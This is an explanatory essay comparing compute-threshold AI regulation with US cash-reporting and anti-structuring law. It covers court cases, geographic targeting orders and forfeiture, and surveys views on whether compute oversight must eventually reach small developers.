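# Whether compute oversight faces the small-actor evasion that expanded anti-money-laundering rules

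## Reporting thresholds for cash and for computing power

Compute oversight regulates artificial intelligence through the computing power, or compute, that developers use to build and run AI models. It usually relies on a threshold, so that developers who train a model with more than a set amount of compute take on duties such as safety plans, incident reports or audits, and those below it have few or none. US banking law has used a similar threshold for decades. Banks must report cash deposits of more than $10,000, and some depositors avoid the report by splitting their money into smaller deposits. For example, $1 million can be split into 102 deposits of at most $9,900, none of which triggers a report by itself. Partly because of such evasion, anti-money-laundering law grew from a rule about large sums into a system that also monitors small ones. If developers can split one large training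 run into a hundred small ones just as easily, AI rules aimed at a few big companies may face the same pressure to cover smaller developers, and perhaps eventually individuals.

### The $10,000 report

According to *Notice to Customers*, a public leaflet from the US Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a financial institution must file a currency transaction report when one person, or someone acting for that person, moves more than $10,000 in cash in a day, in one transaction or several. The institution must take identification and file the report whatever the reason for the cash. The transaction itself is allowed, and the report is not an accusation. McKenzie writes in *Money laundering and AML compliance* that in most cases nobody suspects anything. The report covers only cash because cheques and card payments leave their own records.

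Splitting a sum to avoid the report is a crime called structuring, even when the money was legally obtained. In one of FinCEN's examples, John sells his truck for $15,000 in cash, deposits $7,500 in the morning, and deposits the other $7,500 with a different employee later that day. He faces up to five years in prison and a fine of up to $250,000, and the penalty doubles if the structuring involves more than $100,000 in twelve months or accompanies another crime.

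Structuring is defined by the depositor's purpose, which is hard to infer from the deposits. FFIEC's *Appendix G*, part of the manual that US bank examiners use, warns against assuming that deposits of $9,900 on Monday and $9,900 on Wednesday are structuring. The bank has to look at the customer's history first. McKenzie adds that ordinary cash habits sometimes look exactly like structuring, and that people who had never heard of the offence have faced legal consequences.

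When many people each move a small part of one principal's cash, the practice is known as smurfing. *Structuring Cash Transactions*, a guide from Abrigo, a company that serves banks, similarly defines structuring as splitting the cash and smurfing as using several people or accounts to do it.

A bank's basic defence against customers who split up their cash transactions is to add the transactions together. The rule in eCFR's *§ 1010.313 Aggregation* (the eCFR is the government's online code of federal regulations) counts all of a bank's domestic branches as one. It also treats several cash transactions as one if the bank knows that they are by or for the same person and total more than $10,000 in one business day. The rule therefore depends heavily on what the bank knows. FinCEN's *Currency Transaction Reporting* describes a customer who gives $7,000 to each of two agents of the same money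 transmitter on the same day, for the same recipient. Neither agent knows about the other transaction, but the company knows about both and can add them up to $14,000. If the customer had used two unrelated companies, neither would have known about more than $7,000.

Banks total a customer's cash transactions only within a single day. FinCEN's *Suspicious Activity Reporting (Structuring)* notes that a bank need not add up deposits of $9,900 made on different days, although they still count as structuring if the customer means to avoid the report. Banks cover such cases with suspicious activity reports, which are based on how a transaction looks and can involve amounts well under $10,000. McKenzie puts the number of flagged transactions in the tens of millions, of which fewer than 5% require a report, and FFIEC lists structuring among the suspected crimes that banks report most often. Treasury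 Secretary Scott Bessent has said that the department may raise the thresholds for both kinds of report and give weight to how long a bank has known its customer, according to PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (2026).

### What training compute is

An AI model is essentially a very long list of numbers called parameters. Training sets these numbers by having the model make predictions about a batch of text or other data, calculating how each parameter contributed to the errors, and adjusting all of them to make the next predictions slightly better. Inference means running the trained model, for instance to answer a user's question. Both require an enormous amount of simple arithmetic, measured in floating-point operations (FLOPs), such as a single multiplication. Third Way's *What Are Frontier AI Models?* compares compute to the number of times the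 beads move on an abacus.

Developers measure a training run by its total FLOP. Nvidia's H100, which analysts commonly use as a yardstick for AI computing capacity, performs roughly 10^15 FLOP a second at its peak. At that speed, one chip would need more than 3,000 years to complete a run of 10^26 FLOP. A developer would need about 29,000 H100s, each sustaining 40% of peak speed, to finish in a hundred days.

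That many chips are housed in data centers, buildings designed to supply the power and cooling they need. Egan and Heim (2023) observe in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* that most AI developers cannot practically build their own, so they rent from cloud providers, companies that sell access to their machines over the internet. Providers bill by the chip-hour, which converts easily into a number of operations.

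Most large training runs so far have taken place in large clusters, with the chips wired together at one site, because the chips have to stay synchronized. Each chip handles part of the data or the model, and after every round the chips exchange results so that all start the next round from the same parameters. For a model with hundreds of billions of parameters, one exchange can involve hundreds of gigabytes, and training takes many thousands of rounds. The links inside a data center can handle that traffic, but over ordinary internet connections the chips would spend most of their time waiting, unless the developer used one of the newer methods that exchange far less data.

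Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's research service, list four reasons for regulators to use training compute: it tracks capability, a developer can estimate it before training begins, outsiders can check it, and it costs so much that a high threshold falls on the richest developers. They consider it the best proxy available before a model's release, but think it is getting worse. Newer systems gain much of their ability from compute used at inference, or from training data that other models generate. They advise using a threshold to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models at a given time, not to gauge a fixed level of capability.

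### The thresholds in law

President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI introduced the threshold of 10^26 FLOP into US policy. No model on the market had reached it at the time, according to Maldonado's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. A month later xAI released Grok 3, which Maldonado identifies as the first model to exceed the threshold.

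California's SB 53 kept the threshold after the order ended, defining a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. That total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the initial training (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Most of the law's duties apply only if the developer also had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. New York's RAISE Act originally set a $100 million floor on the cost of compute and covered distilled models, which are smaller models trained to imitate a larger one. Amendments in March 2026 replaced both provisions with California's language. Illinois's governor signed a frontier AI law on July 6, 2026. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, with many duties starting in 2028, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. As of October 2026, only these three states had frontier AI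 laws (American Enterprise Institute, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026).

Congress has been less settled on using FLOP. The draft Great American AI Act of June 2026 used a threshold of 10^26, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The FRONTIER Act, which grew out of the same framework, was introduced in the House on July 23. In Representative Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), Scott Franklin, one of the bill's sponsors, describes its coverage as tied to "substantial AI research and development investments." Such a test is harder to evade by splitting training runs, because research spending adds up across a whole company. In mid-September, Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the eleven bills had reached the House floor.

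The European Union set its threshold ten times lower. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have "high impact capabilities" and so to pose systemic risk. The developer can rebut the presumption, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold. The article also requires the Commission to amend the threshold when needed to keep up with the state of the art. According to Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, the Commission had not committed to doing so in April 2026, even though tens of models were about to cross the threshold. The consolidated text of July 27, 2026 still gives 10^25.

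Reaching these thresholds costs far more than an individual can spend, at least for now. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* (2026), a law review article, cites a projection that the cost of a 10^26 run would fall from about $155 million in 2024 to $31 million by 2029. At those prices, a hundredth of such a run would cost about $1.5 million in 2024 and $310,000 in 2029. A small firm or a shell company could pay for that.

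The cash and AI thresholds count activity over different periods, which affects how easily they can be evaded. The cash total resets every business day, so a depositor can stay under the threshold by spreading deposits over several days. The EU rule counts the cumulative compute used to train a model, with no time limit, and California's total includes compute used after the initial training. A developer who splits one training run across ten sites and six months therefore has the same legal total, although splitting can help conceal it.

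The other difference is who reports. A bank files the currency report about its customer, whereas under the AI laws the developer reports on itself, and an outsider has to notice if it doesn't. Erben and colleagues discuss whistleblower protection and the monitoring of large compute clusters as ways to find undeclared runs, but a run that avoided large clusters would escape the monitoring. Egan and Heim propose putting cloud providers in the bank's position, with know-your-customer duties to verify who their customers are, keep records and report high-risk ones to the government. Rented compute would then leave a trail with a third party, as a cheque does, while chips that a buyer owns outright are closer to cash. Writing about exports to China, Egan and Heim note that a seller cannot take chips back after export, and that a buyer can accumulate individually harmless lots into something significant.

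Staying below a reporting threshold is different from compute structuring, which means splitting or disguising a workload that exceeds the threshold. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* notes a concern that companies will stop just short of 10^26 FLOP or arrange their business to stay under the revenue threshold. A company that openly trains at 9 × 10^25 FLOP isn't hiding anything, like a customer who deposits $9,000 because that is all the cash they have.

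### Fronts and small actors

A small purchase of compute may come from a customer who really is small, or from a front, meaning a person or shell company acting for a larger principal who stays hidden. Suppose a company wants to train a model at 10^26 FLOP in secret and has a hundred shell companies rent 10^24 FLOP each. Each rental looks modest, but anyone who can connect the accounts will find the total. The remedy is the same as in banking, which is to establish who the customers act for and add up their purchases. Under this approach, customers who really are small matter only because their purchases might be part of a larger one.

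The other is a small actor: an individual, small group or small firm acting for itself, with at most a few million dollars for compute. Suppose five people spend $2 million of their own money adapting an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download, to some harmful purpose. Their rentals from all providers add up to $2 million. They have evaded nothing, because no threshold applied to them. Even if cloud providers correctly identified every customer, they would find only five people making a lawful purchase under their real names.

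Currency reports do not catch someone who does serious harm with $8,000 of savings, because the amount is below the reporting threshold. Suspicious activity reports come closer because they respond to behavior, but a version for compute would need some account of what suspicious computing looks like at small scale. Decentralised training falls between the small and large cases. Many people contribute their own computers to one model that has no central owner, so the total computing power is large but no one is secretly directing the contributors. Cash-reporting law could cover a group like this if it intended to evade a report, because the FFIEC's definition of structuring includes people acting together.

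Arguments about evasion often confuse splitting large runs to stay under a threshold with developing dangerous capabilities on little compute, but the two call for different responses. If developers can easily split large runs, there is a strong case for better tracking of total compute use across cloud providers and chip sellers. If a few million dollars buys a dangerous capability, tracking totals does not help, and governments would have to monitor much smaller users or find a defence that does not rely on compute.

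How closely splitting compute among fronts resembles splitting cash depends on four conditions. The thing must be divisible, dividing it must take little time and money, no single intermediary may see the whole, and it must be possible to recombine the parts. Cash meets all four. A bundle of notes can be split anywhere. Splitting it takes some hours in queues and the fees of the smurfs who make the deposits. The customer can always go to another bank. Once the money is in one account, $1 million buys the same things whether it arrived in 102 deposits or one.

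A training run is easy to divide in the narrow sense, since it already consists of small operations spread over thousands of chips. Dividing it between distant sites adds a cost that depends on the engineering. An increase of a tenth would hardly deter a company with $155 million to spend, while a tenfold cost would put the same run above $1.5 billion. A single provider can total a customer's chip-hours across all its data centers, but if the run were split among ten providers, they would have to compare records to find its total, much as two unrelated money transmitters would for a divided payment.

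Compute seems least like cash when the pieces have to be recombined. Money split among a hundred bank accounts still adds up to the full sum, but a hundred models, each trained separately on a hundredth of the compute, can't be added together to make one large model. Sites that split a training run must keep exchanging results for weeks or months, usually over connections that somebody else operates, whereas smurfs can work for the same principal without ever meeting.

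## How split deposits changed anti-money-laundering law

Split deposits led directly to two major expansions of US anti-money-laundering law. In 1986 Congress made it a crime to split transactions to avoid reporting, known as structuring, after several courts had let depositors who did this go free. In 1988 it allowed the Treasury to lower the reporting threshold in chosen geographic areas. Most of the law's other growth, including the duty to check every new customer's identity, came mainly from concern about drugs, terrorism and banks that ignored the rules. For AI, the rules against evasion are a precedent for split training runs, while those against cheap terrorist attacks are closer to a precedent for dangerous small actors.

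### The gap before 1986

Congress passed the Bank Secrecy Act in 1970 because criminals were increasingly using banks. The Act let the Treasury set the dollar threshold for reporting transactions, and the Treasury chose $10,000 in 1972, according to the federal appeals court ruling in *Novedades y Servicios, Inc. v. FinCEN* (9th Cir. 2026). The Treasury could have required reports from anyone who took part in a transaction, but it required them only from financial institutions. A customer who split a large deposit therefore broke no rule that applied to customers, and a bank that saw only small deposits had nothing to report.

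Officials knew for years that people could split transactions to avoid being reported. In July 1981 the Comptroller General, who heads Congress's auditing agency, pointed out that the regulations did not specifically prohibit this. The Treasury had known of flaws in the regulations since 1975 but did not propose changes until 1979. Those changes took effect in July 1980 and still did not address multiple transactions.

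In *United States v. Anzalone*, the First Circuit (1985), the appeals court for most of New England, quoted the auditors' findings and reversed the conviction of a bank customer who had split his transactions. In late 1980 he had bought twelve cheques from one Boston bank, each for less than $10,000 and together worth about $100,000. The cheques paid for bonds for the wife and mother of a public official. The bank filed no reports, and prosecutors charged the customer but not the bank. The court reasoned that neither the Act nor the regulations forbade a customer to split his transactions or required him to tell the bank he was doing so, so he had no fair warning that he could go to prison for it. If the government wanted customers to have such a duty, the court added, it should "require so in plain language."

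Other courts had reached the opposite result, so whether splitting a deposit was a crime depended on where the depositor lived. A Justice Department list of the cases shows the Second, Tenth and Eleventh Circuits siding with the government, and the First, Seventh, Eighth and Ninth ruling against it.

### Making structuring a crime

Congress settled the question in the Money Laundering Control Act of 1986, which made it illegal to structure a transaction to evade the report. The dissent in the Supreme Court's *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994) quotes the Senate Judiciary Committee describing the provision as closing a loophole that *Anzalone* and two similar rulings had created. This is among the clearest links on record between split deposits and new law.

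The new offence did not change the reporting threshold or add duties for people who dealt only in small sums. In the committee's example, a person who turned $18,000 into two $9,000 cheques at different banks to avoid the report would commit a crime. Someone who split $2,000 into four parts would not, because a single $2,000 transaction needed no report.

*Ratzlaf* concerned how much the government had to prove to convict someone of splitting up cash transactions. In October 1988 Waldemar Ratzlaf lost $160,000 at blackjack in a Nevada casino, and a week later he returned with $100,000 in cash. The casino told him that it would have to report any cash payment above $10,000, then provided a limousine and an employee to take him to local banks. He bought a cashier's cheque for less than $10,000 at each of several banks and used the cheques to pay off $76,000 of the debt. A jury convicted him,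 but the Supreme Court reversed the conviction 5–4.

Justice Ginsburg's majority opinion rested on the penalty clause, which applied only to people who broke the law "willfully." She read this to mean that Ratzlaf had to know both that banks had to report and that structuring was illegal. She argued that some people split cash for innocent reasons, such as a fear that bank reports will attract burglars. Justice Blackmun answered in dissent that anyone guilty of structuring already knows about the report and sets out to prevent it. He wrote that proving a defendant also knew structuring was illegal would be "difficult or impossible in most cases," and that the loophole would reopen. The majority thought that juries could infer this knowledge from a defendant's conduct.

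Later in 1994, within months of *Ratzlaf*, Congress adopted Blackmun's position and removed the willfulness requirement for structuring. Prosecutors must now prove that the defendant split transactions, knew that the bank had to report large ones, and meant to evade the report, according to TIGTA's *Criminal Investigation Enforced Structuring Laws Primarily Against Legal Source Funds* (2017), an audit by the Treasury's inspector general for tax administration. They don't have to show that the defendant knew structuring was a crime. This was the second time Congress had reversed court rulings that made splitting safer. The first was in 1986, about a year after *Anzalone*.

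### Reports on smaller transactions

The 1986 offence of splitting deposits was hard to enforce unless somebody examined small deposits. In 1992 Congress authorized the Treasury to require reports of suspicious transactions, and the present suspicious activity report dates from 1996. Banks generally must report suspicious transactions of $5,000 or more, while the threshold for money services businesses, such as currency exchanges, cheque cashers and money transmitters, is $2,000. The reports brought transactions well under $10,000 under routine scrutiny nationwide, which the 1986 offence alone had not done.

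Split deposits were only one reason for suspicious activity reports. Banks also file them for suspected fraud, tax evasion and other crimes, and the government would have wanted that information even if nobody had ever split a deposit. McKenzie says that nobody reads most of the reports after they arrive. Investigators mainly use them to look up people already under suspicion for some other reason.

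According to a bulletin on the website of the OCC, a federal bank regulator, the Treasury also proposed in June 1988 to clarify the rule that a bank must verify the identity of anyone for whom a customer deals in cash. Two courts had read the existing rules narrowly. The proposal was aimed more at people using others to make their transactions than at split deposits, though smurfing combines the two.

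In 1999 FinCEN defined money services businesses as a separate category. They now have to register, run an anti-money-laundering program, and report suspicious transactions, including any that look structured. This change is less closely tied to splitting. Tighter rules at banks gave launderers a reason to take their cash elsewhere whether or not they split it, so regulators would have needed to cover the alternatives anyway.

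### Orders that lowered the threshold

A power Congress gave the Treasury in 1988 is the strongest evidence that splitting deposits can push reporting down to small sums. The Treasury may order businesses in a given area to report transactions above any amount it chooses. Each order can last up to 180 days and may be renewed. According to the Ninth Circuit, Congress added the power in response to concern that launderers were "dealing in transactions below the $10,000 reporting amount," as one representative put it.

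At first the Treasury expected to use these geographic targeting orders narrowly. Under its 1989 rule, it would choose an area, which might be a few city blocks, identify the firms there, and send each an order by certified mail. It kept the orders confidential because criminals who learned of them would move to a branch without one. A 1991 order went to a single money remitter after an informant uncovered evidence of wrongdoing there.

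In August 1996, the Treasury issued the best-known early order, which required money transmitters in the New York area to report cash transfers to Colombia of $750 or more. Investigators believed that drug traffickers were sending their proceeds home in small amounts. Transfers to Colombia through those firms then fell sharply. Customs officers also seized more cash leaving the country, which suggests that some traffickers had gone back to smuggling it.

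In March 2025 FinCEN lowered the cash reporting threshold to $200 for every money services business in 30 ZIP codes near the Mexican border, an area with more than a million people. To move $1 million without triggering a report, a launderer would need 5,000 transactions of $200, compared with 102 deposits under the ordinary threshold. But the covered ZIP codes did not form a continuous area, so a customer could go to a shop in a nearby ZIP code that wasn't covered.

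The order burdened ordinary customers most. Novedades y Servicios, a small San Diego shop whose customers often have no bank account, had never handled a cash transaction over $10,000 and so had never filed a currency report. The new threshold covered at least 99% of its transactions. Its owner, Esperanza Gomez Escobar, estimated that the reports would add at least 14 hours of work a day. During the one week she had to comply, she lost 50% to 60% of the customers she explained the rule to. Some feared the government would put them on a list of criminals, and some said they would use shops in other ZIP codes, one of which was a five-minute drive away.

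She sued, and in July 2026 the Ninth Circuit upheld an injunction that protected businesses in her part of California. The court concluded that FinCEN had probably issued a general rule but called it an order, skipped the public comment that a rule requires, and ignored the cost to businesses. One judge dissented, saying she had not yet shown irreparable harm. A Texas district court also blocked the order, and devoted a section of its opinion in *Texas Association of Money Services Businesses v. Bondi* to FinCEN's failure to consider how cartels would respond.

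The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Texas, upheld the Texas block on December 7, 2026. Chief Judge Jennifer Walker Elrod wrote that FinCEN had "simply plucked the number out of thin air," according to Raw Story's *Deep-red court torches Trump's cartel crackdown over number 'plucked from thin air'* (2026). An internal memo that the government cited in its defence listed only two cases of cartels laundering money through such shops, neither on the border. Two cases are weak support for a rule covering a million people, although they don't show that cartels avoid the shops.

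FinCEN had meanwhile raised the threshold to $1,000 in a second order in September 2025, which also added parts of Arizona. A third order in March 2026 extended coverage to New Mexico. The current version, FinCEN's *Geographic Targeting Order Imposing Recordkeeping and Reporting Requirements* (2026), runs from September 3, 2026 to March 1, 2027 and covers only parts of Texas and New Mexico. Institute for Justice's *FinCEN Renews Financial Surveillance Order Declared Illegal in 9th Circuit* (2026), a statement from Gomez Escobar's lawyers, points out that FinCEN dropped California and Arizona, both in the Ninth Circuit. Businesses that won injunctions against the first order remain exempt. FinCEN also encourages the shops to file suspicious activity reports on customers who evade the $1,000 threshold, so it expects splitting to continue at that threshold.

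FinCEN has also used this power on banks. In August 2026 it renewed an order covering banks and money transmitters in certain Minnesota counties, according to AML Intelligence (2026).

### Inflation and the number of reports

The Treasury has never adjusted the $10,000 threshold for inflation. US consumer prices have risen nearly eightfold since 1972, so a threshold with the same buying power would now be close to $80,000. The man in FinCEN's leaflet who sells his truck for $15,000 in cash would have sold it for about $1,900 in 1972, and his bank would not have had to report the deposit. Inflation has brought many ordinary transactions under the reporting rule without a vote in Congress or a new regulation, though the decline in the use of cash has worked in the opposite direction.

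FinCEN counted 20.8 million currency reports and 4.6 million suspicious activity reports in fiscal year 2023. Besides the changes Treasury Secretary Bessent has floated, a Senate bill of October 2025, the STREAMLINE Act, would raise the currency-reporting threshold to $30,000 and adjust it for inflation every five years. That would restore less than half of the threshold's 1972 value after inflation. It would also make evasion easier, since someone could split $1 million into 34 deposits of up to $29,900. Banks would have to rely more on spotting suspicious patterns.

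### What enforcement did to ordinary depositors

Structuring is a crime even when the money is lawful, so people with no connection to laundering can be convicted of it. FinCEN's *Jury Convicts Defendant of Structuring, No Illicit Origin of Funds Alleged* describes a man convicted over two transactions on a single day, though prosecutors never alleged that his money came from crime.

Forfeiture affected far more people than trials did. When the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) suspects structuring, it can seize the money through a civil case against the property, without charging the owner. TIGTA examined a random sample of such seizures from fiscal years 2012 to 2014. The auditors could identify the source of the money in 278 cases. In 252 of those (91%), they found no evidence of an illegal source or of any crime besides structuring, except for tax violations in 21 cases. In the 231 cases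 without tax violations, the government kept $17.1 million. Most of the owners ran cash-heavy businesses, such as restaurants and gas stations.

The audit covered only seizures whose main legal ground was structuring. Agents who could prove drug dealing may have pursued those cases under other laws, so the 91% doesn't apply to everyone who splits deposits. The auditors also thought many of the patterns might indicate tax avoidance, though investigators had seldom established it. Even so, the IRS said the program was meant to disrupt criminal enterprises, and these cases did little to achieve that.

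Agents usually got a seizure warrant based only on the pattern of deposits and interviewed the owner afterwards, often on the same day and before the owner knew the money was gone. In five of 229 interviews, they told owners about rights such as the right to remain silent. Owners gave realistic explanations in 54 investigations, and in 43 of those the auditors found no sign that agents had considered the explanations. Some federal prosecutors encouraged "quick hit" seizures, which ended in a negotiated settlement and freed investigators for other work. Only one of the 252 owners took the case as far as a judge's ruling, and she won because the government had filed too late.

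Police also had a financial interest in these seizures. Of the $57.5 million the government kept from structuring seizures in fiscal years 2012 to 2015, $24.6 million went to state and local agencies that had helped.

In October 2014 the IRS announced that it would stop seizing lawfully earned money for structuring alone, except in exceptional circumstances. The *New York Times* published an investigation of the seizures the same month. Investigations that led to these seizures fell from 171 in fiscal year 2014 to 22 the next year. In response to the audit of these seizures, the head of IRS criminal investigations said that the law does not distinguish between legal and illegal sources of money and that his division had already changed its policy, according to Accounting Today's *IRS seized funds from lawful activity when pursuing anti-structuring cases*. By the time of the audit, the division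 had written about 1,861 letters inviting owners to ask for their money back and received 454 petitions. Congress wrote a similar limit into law in 2019.

Suspicious activity reports can also hurt innocent customers, though less visibly. McKenzie writes that because the reports are expensive to handle, many banks close a retail customer's account after two of them. Other banks may then turn the customer away because of the closure.

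### Other causes of the expansion

Some of the early trouble came from banks. In 1985 the Bank of Boston pleaded guilty to failing to report about $1.2 billion in cash transfers with foreign banks, which were far above the threshold and went unreported without being split. In *Anzalone*, a customer bought three cheques for $8,500 each on one day. One of the judges thought the bank had clearly broken the rules, because the reporting form told banks to add up same-day transactions they knew about. In *United States v. Bank of New England*, a customer withdrew more than $10,000 in cash by using several cheques at once, each for less than that amount. The bank argued that it had no fair warning that it had to report this, and it lost in 1987. This kind of splitting works only if the bank chooses not to add up the cheques. The 1986 Act told regulators to require compliance programs at banks, a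 requirement better explained by careless or complicit banks than by clever customers.

Drug policy supplied much of the political will for these changes. Congress passed the structuring offence as part of the Anti-Drug Abuse Act of 1986 and created the 1988 power in a second anti-drug law. The 1986 law also made money laundering a crime, with no minimum sum, which would have made sense even if dealers had never split their deposits. Drugs and splitting both help explain the structuring offence, because drug dealers had large sums of cash and split them to stay under the reporting threshold. By contrast, drug policy explains almost all of the 2025 border order. FinCEN's stated aim was to fight the cartels, and the courts found little evidence behind the choice of $200.

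International pressure had some effect on the rules about shell companies. The Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 countries set up in 1989, criticized the United States for not knowing who owned them. In 2021 Congress created a national registry of company owners, which the Treasury has since severely curtailed, according to Law360's *Justices Won't Hear Corporate Transparency Act Challenges*. Such a registry helps against all front companies, including one that makes a single very large deposit instead of splitting it. On cash reporting, the United States has mostly influenced other countries, which have copied its $10,000 threshold.

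Terrorism explains most of the expansion after 2001. The USA PATRIOT Act of that year extended anti-money-laundering programs across the financial industry and led to the requirement that banks verify the identity of everyone who opens an account, whatever the amount. Many terrorist attacks cost little. Someone who sends $300 to pay for one may have no larger sum to split, so adding up that person's transfers wouldn't expose the financing. In 2020 FinCEN, citing the use of small transfers to finance terrorism among other reasons, proposed to cut the threshold for passing on customer information with international transfers from $3,000 to $250. It has now withdrawn the plan, according to Law360's *FinCEN Scraps Unpopular Cross-Border Recordkeeping Plan*.

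## Three views on whether compute oversight must reach individuals

US anti-money-laundering law came to cover small transactions partly because people split large sums and partly because some attacks cost little to fund. Writers on AI policy disagree about whether compute oversight will follow the same path. Some expect the most capable models to keep needing far more compute than a small actor can buy, so that thresholds can continue to exempt small actors. Others think cheaper training will end that exemption. Some of them conclude that governments should tighten control of hardware now, while others conclude that governments should give up on compute thresholds. Researchers with a middle view would use compute controls to gain some months or years to work on defenses.

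### Why thresholds might keep sparing small actors

AI developers need data, algorithms and compute, and only compute is hard to copy. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) bases its case for overseeing compute on that difference. Anyone with a dataset, a training method or a finished model can share it and still have it, whereas chips are physical objects with a very concentrated supply chain. The abstract calls compute "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable." A large cluster uses enough power and space for outsiders to notice it, a seller can refuse to supply chips, and chip-hours can be converted into a count of operations.

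If the most dangerous models need tens of thousands of chips, officials who watch the chip supply and the largest clusters don't need to know what someone with eight chips is doing. Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), an early design for compute monitoring, exempts consumer devices. Specialized AI chips would occasionally save a copy of the model they were training, and developers would keep records that let inspectors check those copies. Governments would track chip sales so that nobody could amass a large untracked stock. Sastry and colleagues' proposals include an international registry of AI chips, reports on training compute, and workload monitoring that protects privacy, according to the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *What Role Can Compute Play in AI Governance*.

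According to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), the compute used to train frontier AI has roughly doubled every six months for the past decade. A small actor with a fixed budget therefore falls further behind the largest developers each year, even though its money buys more compute over time.

An obvious objection is that newer training methods let distant chips work together over slow connections. In *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) think these methods make compute structuring much more feasible. But they argue that the methods change where the chips can be, not how much compute a model needs. The largest cloud companies would keep the advantage of having the most chips, because they can adopt any improvement that a decentralised project discovers. They can also afford very fast memory, which often makes up nearly half the cost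 of the most advanced chips. Kryś and colleagues argue that governments keep some control over the use of even open-weight models, since running one at scale takes specialized compute that most actors can't afford. They expect compute, and export controls on it, to stay relevant for the foreseeable future.

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, has applied similar reasoning to legislation. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) calls for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators stationed inside frontier labs. Under his proposal, the government could block risky training, and a lab would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before letting a much stronger model help build the next one. He opposes a general pause. Duties like these make sense only for an organization large enough to have a lab that an evaluator can enter.

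Heim, Anderljung and colleagues support compute governance but warn in *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, their summary of the 2024 report, that it could introduce new societal risks. Exempting small users is one way to limit those risks.

This argument is mostly about who will build the best models. It gives much weaker support to the claim that models a few years behind the best will be safe in anyone's hands. A small group could have a thousandth of a large developer's compute and still have enough to do serious harm.

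### Acting before small clusters are enough

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026), of the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that governments that one day decide to restrain AI could find that they have already lost the ability to do so. He envisions an international regime that prohibits training above a set amount of compute. States would move every cluster of AI chips above a certain size into monitored data centers, track new chips from the factory, and inspect one another. People could still run existing models, which he does not regard as catastrophically dangerous.

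Such a regime works only while dangerous models need large clusters and models trained below the threshold stay safe. Distributed training could undermine the first condition, because a developer could join many small, permitted clusters into one run. Barnett writes that governments could respond by capping the memory of unmonitored clusters, lowering the size at which monitoring begins, asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic, or giving the search to intelligence agencies. A lower limit would require more intrusive tracking.

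Barnett considers better algorithms a harder problem, since they may bring the compute needed for a dangerous model below the threshold even if nobody splits up their compute. Governments would then have to lower the threshold and monitor ever smaller clusters. If a single consumer graphics card were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model, he thinks compute oversight would probably become infeasible. He therefore wants to restrict research on general AI capabilities and on distributed training to keep the compute needed from falling that far, rather than extend oversight to individuals.

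Those restrictions would apply to researchers instead of chip owners. Barnett suggests that governments track researchers and interview them regularly about their work, and he thinks it helps that few people can meaningfully advance the frontier. He acknowledges that this could fail if researchers move to states that refuse to cooperate, governments hide programs in classified sites, or AI systems take over the research.

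He puts so much weight on stopping training because a finished model is far harder to contain. A frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. The leading open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive, and normal training leaves many copies on many machines. Nobody knows how to prove to a rival state that every copy is gone. If a dangerous model leaked and could run on a small cluster, governments would have to monitor small clusters regardless of training costs.

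Barnett defines "catastrophically dangerous" broadly, to include a model that could cause catastrophic harm directly, one that could substantially help to build such a model, and one that somebody could modify to do either. A model that is good at AI research could therefore qualify without being able to hurt anyone itself. A narrower definition would give governments more time and fewer models to prevent.

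He also sorts the ways of losing control by how easily governments could undo them. Subverted monitoring, corporate lobbying and a state's refusal to admit inspectors are reversible. The spread of chips and the development of distributed training would be difficult to reverse. Algorithmic progress and the creation or release of a dangerous model would be almost impossible to reverse, because nobody can recall a published method or a copied file. Control could also become politically impossible while it was still technically possible, for instance if the economy came to depend on continued AI progress. He answers the objection that great powers would never accept inspections by citing the START treaties, under which the United States and the Soviet Union accepted invasive monitoring of nuclear sites despite deep distrust.

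Because nobody can say in advance where the point of no return lies, Barnett recommends acting early. He says governments should locate existing stocks of chips, require new chips to verify their location in order to function, and keep chip manufacturing concentrated. They should also fund research into distinguishing training from inference, require developers to report capabilities and incidents, and begin talks between the United States and China. States could also limit direct sales of AI chips to small buyers and steer those buyers to cloud services, which would affect small actors right away. A university lab or startup could still use the chips but might not be able to own them. Barnett thinks such steps would cost relatively little today.

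The measures might not be ready in time. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reviewed 20 proposed hardware mechanisms and found that those most needed to verify a treaty, such as chips that count their own operations, are the least mature. Ansari expects them to take years to develop and roll out, about as long as chipmaking is likely to stay concentrated enough to make them practical. Uncertainty about the point of no return also makes it hard to show a skeptical government that the restrictions are needed yet, or that they would still work.

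### Why critics would abandon the thresholds

Many critics share Barnett's expectation that costs will keep falling, but take it as a reason not to build the regime at all. Dean Ball, a policy writer, described the problem with thresholds in *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, published in his newsletter in autumn 2024. If a government leaves a FLOP threshold unchanged, cheaper compute pushes more startups and other small developers over it. If the government raises the threshold to spare them, it misses dangerous models, because developers learn to get the same capability from less compute. Ball's example was GPT-4, released in March 2023 with a reported 1.8 trillion parameters. Eighteen months later, models with 8 billion parameters matched it on key benchmarks.

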